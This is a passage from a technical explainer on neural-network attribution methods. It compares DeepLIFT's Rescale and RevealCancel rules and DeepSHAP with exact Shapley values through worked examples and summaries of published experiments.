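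The Rescale rule doesn't apply to max-pooling because max-pooling has several inputs. Shrikumar and colleagues list the handling of maxima as an open question. Ancona and colleagues follow the public DeepLIFT code of the time and keep the ordinary gradient, which goes entirely to the largest input. This can break completeness if a different input is largest in the reference run. For $\max(a, b)$ at $(3, 1)$ with reference $(0, 2)$, the output rises from 2 to 3, but the scores are 3 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The rule also doesn't cover products of two signals, as in gates and attention.

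### Right total, approximate split

In the saturation example at $(1, 1)$, the pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and the hidden unit's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is $-1/-2 = 0.5$. The weights from each input to the hidden unit and from the hidden unit to the output are all −1, so each input has a multiplier of $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$. Each input changes by 1, so both scores are 0.5, equal to the Shapley values.

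At $(1, 0.5)$ the Rescale scores no longer match the Shapley values exactly. The pre-activation falls from 1 to −0.5, so the ratio is $-1/-1.5 = 2/3$ and the scores are 0.67 and 0.33. To compute the Shapley values, we need the network's outputs, which are 0 at $(0, 0)$, 1 at $(1, 0)$, 0.5 at $(0, 0.5)$ and 1 at $(1, 0.5)$. The first input adds 1 if it switches first and 0.5 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the second input.

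Rescale uses only the first and last of those four outputs. The output rises by 1 between them, and Rescale splits this increase 2 to 1, in the ratio of the input changes. It therefore cannot account for the fact that $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is present.

Chen and colleagues describe the approximation as treating all the inputs to a unit as a single player, so that they switch together. That player's Shapley value is the unit's whole output change, which is why the total is right. Rescale then divides this value among the inputs in proportion to their terms. They call this a 1-partition approximation, and note that using more groups brings in more information, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

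The error depends on the network and the input. All the examples below use $(0, 0)$ as the reference:

| Network and input | Gradient times input | Rescale | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The same at (1, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| The same at (10, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at (3, 1) | 3, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
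| The two-layer network at (2, 1) | 14, −6 | 10, −5 | 13, −8 |

At $(10, 1)$ either input alone saturates the unit, so the Shapley values are equal. Rescale still gives the first input ten times as much attribution as the second.

The last row shows that completeness is not a measure of accuracy. The network is the earlier $f = 3h_1 - h_2 + 4h_3 + 1$. Rescale's scores add up to the correct total of 5, while gradient times input's add up to 8 but are closer to the Shapley values for both features. Most of Rescale's error comes from $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3x_2)$, which is inactive at both the input and the reference and so has a ratio of 0. At the mixed input $(2, 0)$, $h_3$ is active and adds 8 to the output. Rescale leaves out this contribution because $x_2$ cancels $x_1$ in the full input, a problem that the RevealCancel rule addresses.

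### When Rescale equals epsilon-LRP

The two methods give the same scores under three conditions: the reference is all zeros, the network has no biases, and every activation function satisfies $g(0) = 0$, as ReLU and tanh do. Ancona and colleagues prove this by following the reference through the network. With zero inputs and no biases, every pre-activation in the first layer is 0. Since $g(0) = 0$, the first layer outputs only zeros, and the same then happens in every later layer. So $z' = 0$ and $g(z') = 0$ at every unit, and the Rescale ratio becomes

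$$\frac{g(z) - g(z')}{z - z'} = \frac{g(z)}{z}.$$

Epsilon-LRP uses this factor when $\epsilon$ is negligible. Both methods then multiply by the input value, because $x_i - 0 = x_i$, so their scores agree.

If all the activation functions are also ReLUs, epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input, and so does Rescale. Some accounts leave out the conditions. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in the tutorial *Robust Explainability*, write that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient times input, with no qualification. Koenen and Wright do mention the zero reference and $g(0) = 0$ when they summarise the result, but these two conditions aren't enough. One small network for each missing condition shows why:

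- **Biases.** The saturation example has ReLUs and a zero reference. At $(1, 1)$, Rescale gives 0.5 and 0.5, and gradient times input gives 0 and 0.
- **Other activation functions.** The unit $\tanh(x_1 + x_2)$ has no bias and $\tanh(0) = 0$. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero reference, Rescale and epsilon-LRP give each input about 0.48, and gradient times input gives about 0.07.
- **A nonzero reference.** For the linear model $f = 2x$ at $x = 3$ with reference 1, Rescale gives 4 and gradient times input gives 6.

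A user who relied on the looser claim would skip DeepLIFT in the saturated networks it was meant for. Real networks usually have biases, so the two methods should normally differ unless the network is close to linear. For example, Ancona and colleagues trained a very shallow network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It behaved almost linearly, and all the methods they tested were equivalent on it.

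### Integrated gradients, one layer at a time

Integrated gradients is a slower method that also starts from a reference. It moves the input along a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by $x_i - x'_i$. For a single unit $g(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\Delta x_i\int_0^1 w_i\,g'(z' + \alpha\,\Delta z)\,d\alpha = w_i\,\Delta x_i\,\frac{g(z) - g(z')}{\Delta z},$$

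which is the Rescale score. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) prove this in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* and describe Rescale as a layerwise version of integrated gradients. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, the two methods agree exactly, since both add up the scores from the individual hidden units.

With more layers they can differ, because Rescale multiplies the average slopes of successive layers, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. Consider

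$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\bigr)$$

at $(2, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line, the output stays at 0 for the first two thirds of the way and the gradient is $(1, 1)$ for the last third. Integrated gradients therefore gives $2/3$ and $1/3$. Rescale uses ratios of $1/2$ and $1$ for the inner units and $1/2$ for the outer one, so it gives 0.5 and 0.5. The output is 0 unless both features are present, so the exact Shapley values are also 0.5 and 0.5. Rescale happens to be the better approximation of the Shapley values here, even though it is often described as a shortcut to integrated gradients.

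Rescale and integrated gradients tend to give similar scores in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between them on image and text tasks, except in a recurrent network with multiplicative gates. Deng and colleagues expect similar scores when there are few layers. Rescale also takes much less computation, since integrated gradients needs 50 to 200 passes according to Nielsen and colleagues. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains vision models in terms of concepts, offers DeepLIFT as a single-point alternative to the integral, which takes more computation.

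The gain over plain gradients depends on the task. Shrikumar and colleagues tested how well each method identified the pixels to erase to shift the network's prediction from one handwritten digit toward another. Integrated gradients, which avoids both the saturation problem and the bias jump, did about as well as gradient times input, which led them to conclude that neither problem is common on this data.

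Because Rescale works layer by layer, its scores depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. For example, a network can calculate the largest of three inputs as $\max(\max(x_1, x_2), x_3)$ or as $\max(x_1, \max(x_2, x_3))$, building each maximum from a ReLU by the identity $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. The two networks have the same output for every input. But at $(3, 2, 0)$ with reference $(0, 1, 2)$, Rescale gives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ scores of 1.125, 0.375 and −0.5 in the first network, and 1, 0.44 and −0.44 in the second. Shapley values and exact integrated gradients depend only on the function, so they are the same for both networks.

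*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) reports that DeepLIFT gave the best results in its experiments on scoring hidden units and ran faster than integrated gradients. It also notes that DeepLIFT may not always be preferable because it depends on the implementation. The experiments used DeepLIFT's default settings, with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected ones, so they don't test Rescale alone.

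### Explaining the logit or the probability

The user also has to choose which output to explain. A classifier with two classes usually ends in a sigmoid, which turns a score called the *logit* into a probability. Shrikumar and colleagues use the logit $x_1 + x_2$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, where the probability is 0.5:

| Input | Probability | Scores for the probability | Scores for the logit |
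|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | almost 1 | 0.5, 0 | 50, 0 |
| (100, 100) | almost 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 100, 100 |

From the first input to the second, the evidence from $x_1$ doubles but its score for the probability halves. The probability can rise by at most 0.5, and for the second input the Rescale rule divides that increase between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This is why Shrikumar and colleagues recommend starting from the logit, particularly when comparing scores across inputs.

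The drop to 0.25 isn't an error of the Rescale rule, because the exact Shapley values for the probability match its scores to many decimal places. Either feature alone is enough to bring the probability almost to 1. Scores for the probability show how the features moved the final prediction, while scores for the logit show how much evidence each feature supplied, including evidence beyond what was enough to bring the probability close to 1.

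With more than two classes, the network produces one logit per class and ends in a softmax. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A feature that raises all the logits equally therefore has no effect on the prediction, but it still gets a positive contribution to each of them. To correct for this, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the feature's average contribution over all $n$ classes:

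$$C'_{x_i c} = C_{x_i c} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{x_i k}.$$

If a feature contributes 5, 4 and 3 to the logits of three classes, the corrected contributions are 1, 0 and −1. A feature that contributes 4 to each gets 0 for all three.

The correction needs only one backward pass. Because the pass is linear in the signal at the output, starting it with $1 - 1/n$ at the chosen class and $-1/n$ at each of the others gives the corrected scores. These scores add up to the change in the chosen logit minus the average change over all the logits.

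Subtracting the average compares a class with all the others at once. Explaining the difference between the logits for 8 and 3 shows more directly why the network chose an 8 over a 3. Shrikumar and colleagues did this in their digit experiment, ranking pixels by their score for the original class minus their score for the target class.

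## The RevealCancel rule: separating positive and negative contributions

The Rescale rule can miss an input's effect when another input cancels it, as happened at the unit $h_3$ in the two-layer network. Shrikumar and colleagues show the problem with a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs:

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

For the input $(5, 3)$ and the reference $(0, 0)$, the hidden unit's pre-activation and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the Rescale ratio is 1. Input $i_1$ contributes 5 directly and −5 through the hidden unit, so its Rescale score is 0. Input $i_2$ contributes 3 through the hidden unit, so its score is 3.

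The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 1.5. The output stays at 0 until both inputs are present, so whichever input switches second gets credit for the whole 3. Gradient times input and integrated gradients have the same error as Rescale, because $i_1$ is larger than $i_2$ along the whole straight line from the reference to the input and the gradient is $(0, 1)$ everywhere on it.

Rescale mishandles $i_2$ at the hidden unit. Switching on $i_2$ lowers that unit's output by 3 only if $i_1$ is already present. Without $i_1$, the pre-activation falls to −3 and the output stays at 0. Rescale doesn't account for this difference because it computes its ratio from the two complete runs alone.

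### Two players at each unit

RevealCancel sorts the terms $w_i\,\Delta x_i$ of a unit's weighted sum by sign. Write $\Delta z^+$ for the sum of the positive terms and $\Delta z^-$ for the sum of the negative ones, so that $z = z' + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-$. The rule then divides the change in the unit's output $y = g(z)$ into two parts:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(z' + \Delta z^+) - g(z')\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(z) - g(z' + \Delta z^-)\bigr],$$

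$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[g(z' + \Delta z^-) - g(z')\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(z) - g(z' + \Delta z^+)\bigr].$$

These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive sum and the negative sum. In each formula, the first bracket is the player's effect when it switches on first, and the second bracket is its effect when it switches on second. In either order the two players' effects add up to $g(z) - g(z')$, so $\Delta y^+ + \Delta y^- = \Delta y$ and completeness holds.

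RevealCancel then divides each player's share among its members in proportion to their terms. The multiplier is $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ for positive terms and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$ for negative terms.

In the example, $\Delta z^+ = 5$ comes from $i_1$ and $\Delta z^- = -3$ comes from $i_2$:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(5 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 0) = 3.5, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(2 - 5) = -1.5.$$

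Subtracting the hidden unit's output from $i_1$ gives contributions of $5 - 3.5 = 1.5$ for $i_1$ and $0 - (-1.5) = 1.5$ for $i_2$. For any two positive inputs, the same calculation gives each input half of the minimum.

The agreement with the Shapley values is no accident. If a unit has two inputs and their terms have opposite signs, each player consists of a single input, so the rule computes the unit's exact Shapley values. All three hidden units of the earlier two-layer network are of this kind at $(2, 1)$:

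| Hidden unit | Weight in the output | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| $h_3$ | 4 | 1 | −1 |

The output is a weighted sum of these units, and Shapley values are linear, so the totals are exact too. They are $7.5 + 1.5 + 4 = 13$ for $x_1$ and $-1.5 - 2.5 - 4 = -8$ for $x_2$, compared with 10 and −5 under Rescale.

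### Carrying the two parts through a linear layer

Under Rescale, all the inputs to a unit share one ratio, so ordinary backpropagation through the weights is enough. RevealCancel needs two ratios per unit. In the minimum example they are $3.5/5 = 0.7$ for $i_1$ and $-1.5/{-3} = 0.5$ for $i_2$. The backward pass therefore has to know, for every connection, whether its term was positive or negative. If $m_j$ is the multiplier from the output of unit $j$ to the final output, a unit $i$ in the layer below gets

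$$m_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\,r_{ji}\,m_j, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{cases}\Delta y_j^+/\Delta z_j^+ & \text{if } w_{ji}\Delta x_i > 0,\\[2pt] \Delta y_j^-/\Delta z_j^- & \text{if } w_{ji}\Delta x_i < 0.\end{cases}$$

A hidden unit's change $\Delta x_i$ also has a positive part $\Delta x_i^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x_i^-$, which come from the two players at its nonlinearity. The Linear rule puts both parts into the group that matches the sign of the whole term $w_{ji}\,\Delta x_i$.

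In the remaining case, the parts cancel completely and the term has no sign. Unit $h_3$ outputs 0 in both runs, but its change consists of +1 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. A multiplier of 0 would keep the total correct but lose both contributions, so the two-layer network would get scores of 9 and −4. Shrikumar and colleagues instead assign half of the weight to each group, which is equivalent to averaging the two ratios.

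RevealCancel adds little computation, since it needs only two more evaluations of the activation function at each unit and still takes one backward pass. It is harder to implement because overriding the gradient of the activation function is no longer enough. Koenen and Wright's R package innsight applies RevealCancel only where the activation directly follows its linear layer, and otherwise uses Rescale.

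### Inputs with the same sign

If all the terms at a unit have the same sign, one of the two players is empty and RevealCancel reduces to Rescale. The scores therefore remain 0.75 and 0.25 for the threshold unit at $(3, 1)$ and 0.91 and 0.09 for the saturation example at $(10, 1)$, although the two inputs have equal Shapley values in each example.

Deng and colleagues describe the same limitation in terms of interactions. At each layer, RevealCancel gives half of any interaction between positive and negative inputs to each side, then divides each half among the inputs on that side as Rescale would. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_3$ are on the positive side and $x_2$ is on the negative side. The rule gives $1/6$ of an interaction term $x_1x_2x_3^2$ to $x_1$, $1/2$ to $x_2$ and $1/3$ to $x_3$, while the Shapley value gives each a third.

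RevealCancel can be further from the Shapley values than Rescale. Consider the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_9 - x_{10})$ with every input equal to 1 and a reference of all zeros. Input $x_{10}$ lowers the output by 1 unless it is added first, which happens in one order out of ten, so its Shapley value is −0.9. Rescale gives −1. RevealCancel gives −0.5, because it groups the positive and negative inputs into two players, and the negative player comes first in half of the orders. This two-player game approximates the full game well when there are few inputs, but it puts too much weight on the case where all the positive or all the negative inputs are absent.

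### The RevealCancel-Mean variant

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, write the rule with a general threshold $t$. Inputs with $w_i\,\Delta x_i > t$ form one player and the rest form the other, and $t = 0$ gives the original rule. They also propose a variant called RevealCancel-Mean but never state its threshold. The name suggests the mean of the terms $w_i\,\Delta x_i$, so the calculations below assume that.

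For the threshold unit at $(3, 1)$, the terms are 3 and 1 and their mean is 2, so the two inputs become separate players. Neither activates the unit alone, so each gets 0.5, its exact Shapley value. The variant is exact for any single unit with two inputs, because the mean separates the terms whenever they differ, and inputs with equal terms share the change equally, as the symmetry axiom requires.

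With three or more inputs it has a weakness that the original rule avoids, since a nonzero threshold can put positive and negative terms in the same group, where they cancel unseen. At $(10, 2, 3)$ the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ has terms 10, 2 and −3 with a mean of 3, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ end up together. The last-but-one row below shows the effect, and all rows use a reference of zeros:

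| Network and input | Rescale | RevealCancel | RevealCancel-Mean | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(i_1, i_2)$ at (5, 3) | 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| The two-layer network at (2, 1) | 10, −5 | 13, −8 | 13, −8 | 13, −8 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at (3, 1) | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (10, 1) | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
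| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ at (10, 2, 3) | 10, 2, −3 | 8.75, 1.75, −1.5 | 9.5, 1, −1.5 | 9.17, 1.67, −1.83 |
| Ten-input unit: $x_1$ to $x_9$ each; $x_{10}$ | 1; −1 | 0.94; −0.5 | 0.94; −0.5 | 0.99; −0.9 |

Chen and colleagues tested the variant on a single function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$, with a reference of zeros. They drew 100 inputs, with each feature a random integer between −1000 and 1000, and measured the mean absolute difference between each rule's scores and the exact Shapley values. RevealCancel-Mean was much closer to the exact values than Rescale and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel, and its computation scales no worse. Two players should work well for a unit with only four inputs, but the experiment didn't test units with hundreds of inputs or networks with several layers.

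### The two original experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues compared the rules on handwritten digits and simulated DNA. For the digits, they trained a network with two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filter at every position) and one fully connected layer, and it reached 99.2% test accuracy. In the pixel-erasing test, they tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) whose scores most favoured the original class over the target class. They measured how far this shifted the log-odds from the original class to the target class over 1,000 test images of the original digit.

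DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other backpropagation methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. The test is relevant to Shapley values because erased pixels are set to 0, which is both the background and the reference value, so each altered image is a mixed input. But the test uses only one mixed input per image and target, and it depends on the ranking of the pixels, not the size of their scores.

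The correct answer is clearer in the DNA experiment. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted zero to three copies of the binding patterns, or *motifs*, of two proteins called GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network, with two convolutional layers, average pooling and a fully connected layer, learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was, and whether TAL1 was.

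For each test sequence, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" took the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores within each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task. On the task that requires both motifs, matches to either motif should score high, and higher still in sequences that contain both.

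This last task resembles the minimum example, since neither motif is enough alone. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes wrongly gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less in a sequence that contained both motifs. RevealCancel, used in the fully connected layer, never made this error. Guided backpropagation times input, which discards negative signals during the backward pass, also avoided the error, but it wrongly gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task.

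Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the convolutional layers worked best overall and gave less noisy scores than using RevealCancel in every layer. This combination later became the default in the DeepLIFT package. On the digits, however, using Rescale in some layers had made the results worse, so the best rule for a convolutional layer depends on the data.

### When Rescale is preferable

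Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the noise to what the convolutional units do. If a unit detects a motif, a pre-activation below its threshold may mean only that a stretch of random DNA slightly resembles the motif by chance. The unit stays off, so the letters in that stretch should ideally get no credit.

The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 2)$ shows how Rescale and RevealCancel differ. Its pre-activation is −1 at $(3, 2)$ and −2 at the reference $(0, 0)$, so it outputs 0 in both runs. Rescale gives both inputs a score of 0, while RevealCancel gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.5, because $x_1$ alone would have activated the unit. In a long sequence, many such cases can leave pairs of positive and negative scores scattered over letters that are irrelevant to the prediction.

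But 0.5 and −0.5 are also the exact Shapley values of this unit, so Rescale moves away from the Shapley values when it suppresses them. A user who suppresses them on purpose is deciding that an effect that appears only at a mixed input shouldn't count. That is sensible if the mixed input is a meaningless string of letters, but not if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the chest pain and the cancelling symptom from the heart-attack example, because a doctor would want to see both.

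### Later evaluations

Later tests that isolate RevealCancel are hard to find. Chen and colleagues mainly used Rescale in the rest of their experiments and wrote that RevealCancel needs more empirical evaluation.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) provides indirect evidence on keeping positive and negative contributions separate. Sixt et al. replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checked whether the attributions changed. Attributions that depend on what the network computes should change. They ran this test on many methods that modify backpropagation, using 200 images for each of three image classifiers, and only DeepLIFT passed.

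Several of the other rules, including LRP's z-plus rule, pass back only positive relevance. Sixt and colleagues prove that the effect of the later layers then fades with depth, until the heatmap looks nearly the same whichever class it is meant to explain. DeepLIFT's Linear rule prevents this because negative weights let positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way. The result supports separating the two signs only if they can still mix between layers, and it isn't a comparison of RevealCancel with Rescale.

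Applications tend to assume that the approximation is good. In *ISeeU*, Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2019) trained a network on records of 22,413 intensive-care patients to predict who would die. They describe RevealCancel as DeepLIFT's rule for nonlinear units, and present the scores for each measurement and hour as approximate Shapley values. They judge whether the scores make medical sense, for instance whether a patient's youth counts against a prediction of death, but report no comparison with exact or sampled Shapley values.

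## DeepSHAP: chaining layers and averaging over references

The Rescale and RevealCancel rules apply to a weighted sum followed by an activation function. They do not cover max-pooling or decision trees, and each run of DeepLIFT compares the input with a single reference. DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT to more kinds of components. It computes Shapley values for every component that has a fast formula for them and connects the components with DeepLIFT's multipliers. In its current form, it also averages the scores over many references.

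### Solving the components and chaining them

Lundberg and Lee list three kinds of component whose Shapley values are easy to compute: linear layers, activation functions with one input, and max-pooling units. For the first two, DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules already give the Shapley values. For a max-pooling unit with $M$ inputs, a special algorithm sorts the inputs and computes how likely each one is to raise the maximum when the inputs switch in random order. This takes on the order of $M^2$ steps instead of $M2^M$.

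Lundberg and Lee illustrate the Shapley values of a maximum, with every input's reference set to 0, using a story about three men. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together win a dollar for each correct answer in the best score, which comes to \$5. Either of the first two men could have won the first \$4, so they split it equally, but only the first man could have won the last dollar. The Shapley values are therefore 3, 2 and 0, whereas the gradient of the maximum would give all \$5 to the first man. When Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, the most common answer agreed much better with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT or LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around the input). This supports the Shapley value as a way of sharing credit, but it does not test how well DeepSHAP approximates it in a deep network.

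The same calculation corrects the scores in the earlier max-pooling example. For $\max(a, b)$ at $(3, 1)$ with reference $(0, 2)$, the gradient gave scores of 3 and 0, although the output rose by only 1. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1.

DeepSHAP then divides each component's Shapley values by the changes in its inputs to get multipliers, which it combines using DeepLIFT's chain rule. With a single reference, DeepSHAP and Rescale therefore give identical scores unless the network has a nonlinear component with several inputs, such as max-pooling.

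Lundberg and Lee describe DeepLIFT's way of combining components as "equivalent to linearizing the non-linear components of a neural network". They objected that DeepLIFT chose its linearization heuristically, whereas Deep SHAP "derives an effective linearization from the SHAP values computed for each component". Both methods replace a component with a linear function that reproduces its total change between the reference run and the actual run. But when an input mixes reference and actual values, the component may receive only part of the change in its own inputs and respond differently from the linear function, so exact SHAP values for each component do not guarantee exact SHAP values for the whole network.

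### The recursion and its completeness proof

Chen and colleagues generalise the chain so that each link can be a whole model. Their 2022 article calls the result G-DeepSHAP. Suppose that models $h_1, \dots, h_k$ run one after another, and write $f_i$ for the first $i$ of them combined. Let $\Delta^{(i)}_q$ be the change in output $q$ of $f_i$ between the reference and the actual input, and let $\Phi^{(i)}_{pq}$ be the share of that change that an attribution method gives to input $p$ of model $h_i$. The last model has one output, so its attributions are simply $\psi^{(k)}_p = \Phi^{(k)}_p$. Every earlier model gets

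$$\psi^{(i)}_p = \sum_q \Phi^{(i)}_{pq}\,\frac{\psi^{(i+1)}_q}{\Delta^{(i)}_q}, \qquad i = k-1, \dots, 1.$$

The fraction is the multiplier for output $q$. Chen and colleagues set it to 0 when its denominator is 0. The attributions of the original features are $\psi^{(1)}$.

Completeness holds at every link if the method used for each model satisfies it, so that $\sum_p \Phi^{(i)}_{pq} = \Delta^{(i)}_q$. The induction is the same as for DeepLIFT's chain rule. The last model's attributions add up to $f_k(x) - f_k(x')$ by assumption, and each step back keeps this total:

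$$\sum_p \psi^{(i)}_p = \sum_q \frac{\psi^{(i+1)}_q}{\Delta^{(i)}_q}\sum_p \Phi^{(i)}_{pq} = \sum_q \psi^{(i+1)}_q.$$

The last equality cancels $\Delta^{(i)}_q$, which is valid only when it is nonzero. When it is 0, the recursion drops the term, and the total stays correct only if $\psi^{(i+1)}_q$ was already 0. The methods that Chen and colleagues use for the links meet this condition because they all give a score of 0 to an input that does not change.

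The convention for zero denominators can still lose the effects of inputs that cancel each other. DeepLIFT avoids this by using the slope. Chen and colleagues prove that the recursion is exact if every model in the series is linear, but the result also requires the intermediate differences to be nonzero. If one model computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the next passes it on unchanged, both features get 0 at $(1, 1)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, although their Shapley values are 1 and −1.

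### Trees and loss functions as links

A decision tree's output is constant except for jumps at thresholds, so ordinary backpropagation through it gives a gradient of 0 almost everywhere. DeepSHAP avoids this problem because it needs only the tree's Shapley values, which the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exactly for a given reference.

For example, let a network compute the score $s = 2x_1 + x_2$, and let a tree output 10 if $s > 4$ and $x_3 > 0.5$, and 0 otherwise. At $(2, 1, 1)$ with a reference of zeros, $s$ rises from 0 to 5 and the tree's output from 0 to 10. The output rises only if both $s$ and $x_3$ change, so each gets 5. The multiplier for $s$ is $5/5 = 1$, which gives $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The scores of 4, 1 and 5 sum to 10, the change in output. The exact Shapley values are 3.33 each, because $x_1$ alone raises $s$ only to 4, so the output stays at 0 unless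 all three features are present.

Chen and colleagues apply DeepSHAP to lending, where a bank's model may take credit and fraud scores from other companies as inputs. Those companies will not share their models, so on its own the bank can only explain its decision in terms of their scores. Instead, the bank sends each company the attribution of its score, and the company divides it among the original features and sends back the results. All the companies have to use the same references, and the bank has to send a separate attribution for each reference because the denominators differ. In a simulation with home-equity credit data, the resulting attributions showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of an applicant's oldest account.

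The chain can also end in a loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to a logit that rises from 0 to 2, and the correct label is 1. The logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$ for a logit of $z$, falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The multiplier is $-0.57/2 = -0.28$, so the first feature contributes −0.85 to the loss, which improves the prediction, and the second contributes 0.28, which worsens it.

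Chen and colleagues used loss attributions to look for errors in data. They trained a tree model to predict mortality from US health surveys from 1999 to 2008, then changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in some of the later surveys. Attributions for the model's output kept roughly the same shape as in the training data, so the error was hard to see. Attributions for the loss revealed it among people who had died, because the inflated weights led the model to misclassify many of them. The error stayed hidden among survivors because a higher weight lowers the model's predicted risk, so the change only made its correct predictions more confident.

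### Why the scores are averaged, not the references

With a set $D$ of references, the usual definition of "feature absent" is to draw its value from $D$ without regard to the values of the features that are present. Shapley values under this definition are called *interventional*, and their set function is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} v_{x'}(S),$$

where $v_{x'}(S)$ is the network's output at the mixed input for $S$ with reference $x'$. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of values of $v$, so inserting this average and exchanging the two sums gives

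$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D}\phi_i(x'),$$

where $\phi_i(x')$ is the exact Shapley value with $x'$ as the only reference. The interventional value is therefore the average of the single-reference values, and the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the references. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2019 and changed DeepSHAP accordingly.

The 2017 version used one reference, the mean input. Lundberg and Lee reached it through two approximations: they assumed that the features are independent, and then that the model is linear, which lets the average move inside the function and turns $E[f(\cdot)]$ into $f(E[\cdot])$. For a linear model, both versions give $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. For a nonlinear model, the mean reference generally gives a different answer. The threshold unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at $(3, 1)$ shows how different, with $(0, 0)$ and $(4,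 2)$ as the references:

| Reference | DeepSHAP | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (4, 2) | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Average of the two rows above | −0.125, −0.375 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Mean input (2, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The unit outputs 0 and 3 at the two references, so the actual output of 1 is below their average of 1.5. At the mean input the unit outputs 0, which makes the actual output look high and gives $x_1$ a positive score. The exact Shapley values for the mean input have the same error, so it comes from the reference and not from the backward pass.

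The theorem applies to exact single-reference values, but DeepSHAP averages approximate ones, and using more references does not remove the approximation error, as the third row shows. Each reference also adds computation, because it has its own ratios and needs its own backward pass. Chen and colleagues found in convergence tests that 1,000 references gave consistent attributions, and they suggest repeating the calculation with different samples to check.

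Drawing absent features independently of the present ones can produce inputs that never occur in the data, and the network's behaviour on those inputs may not matter to anyone using it. This is an argument for drawing absent features in a way that preserves their correlations with the present ones. Chen and colleagues still prefer the interventional definition, because it gives no credit to features that the model ignores and because researchers disagree about how to estimate the alternative.

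### Choosing the references

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the reference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They explained a convolutional network's predictions for three photographs of black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. The dark pixels got very little attribution when the reference was an all-black image, but a large share when the references were 1,000 random training images. Integrated gradients and IME, a method that estimates Shapley values from random feature orders, showed the same bias, so the backward pass is not its cause.

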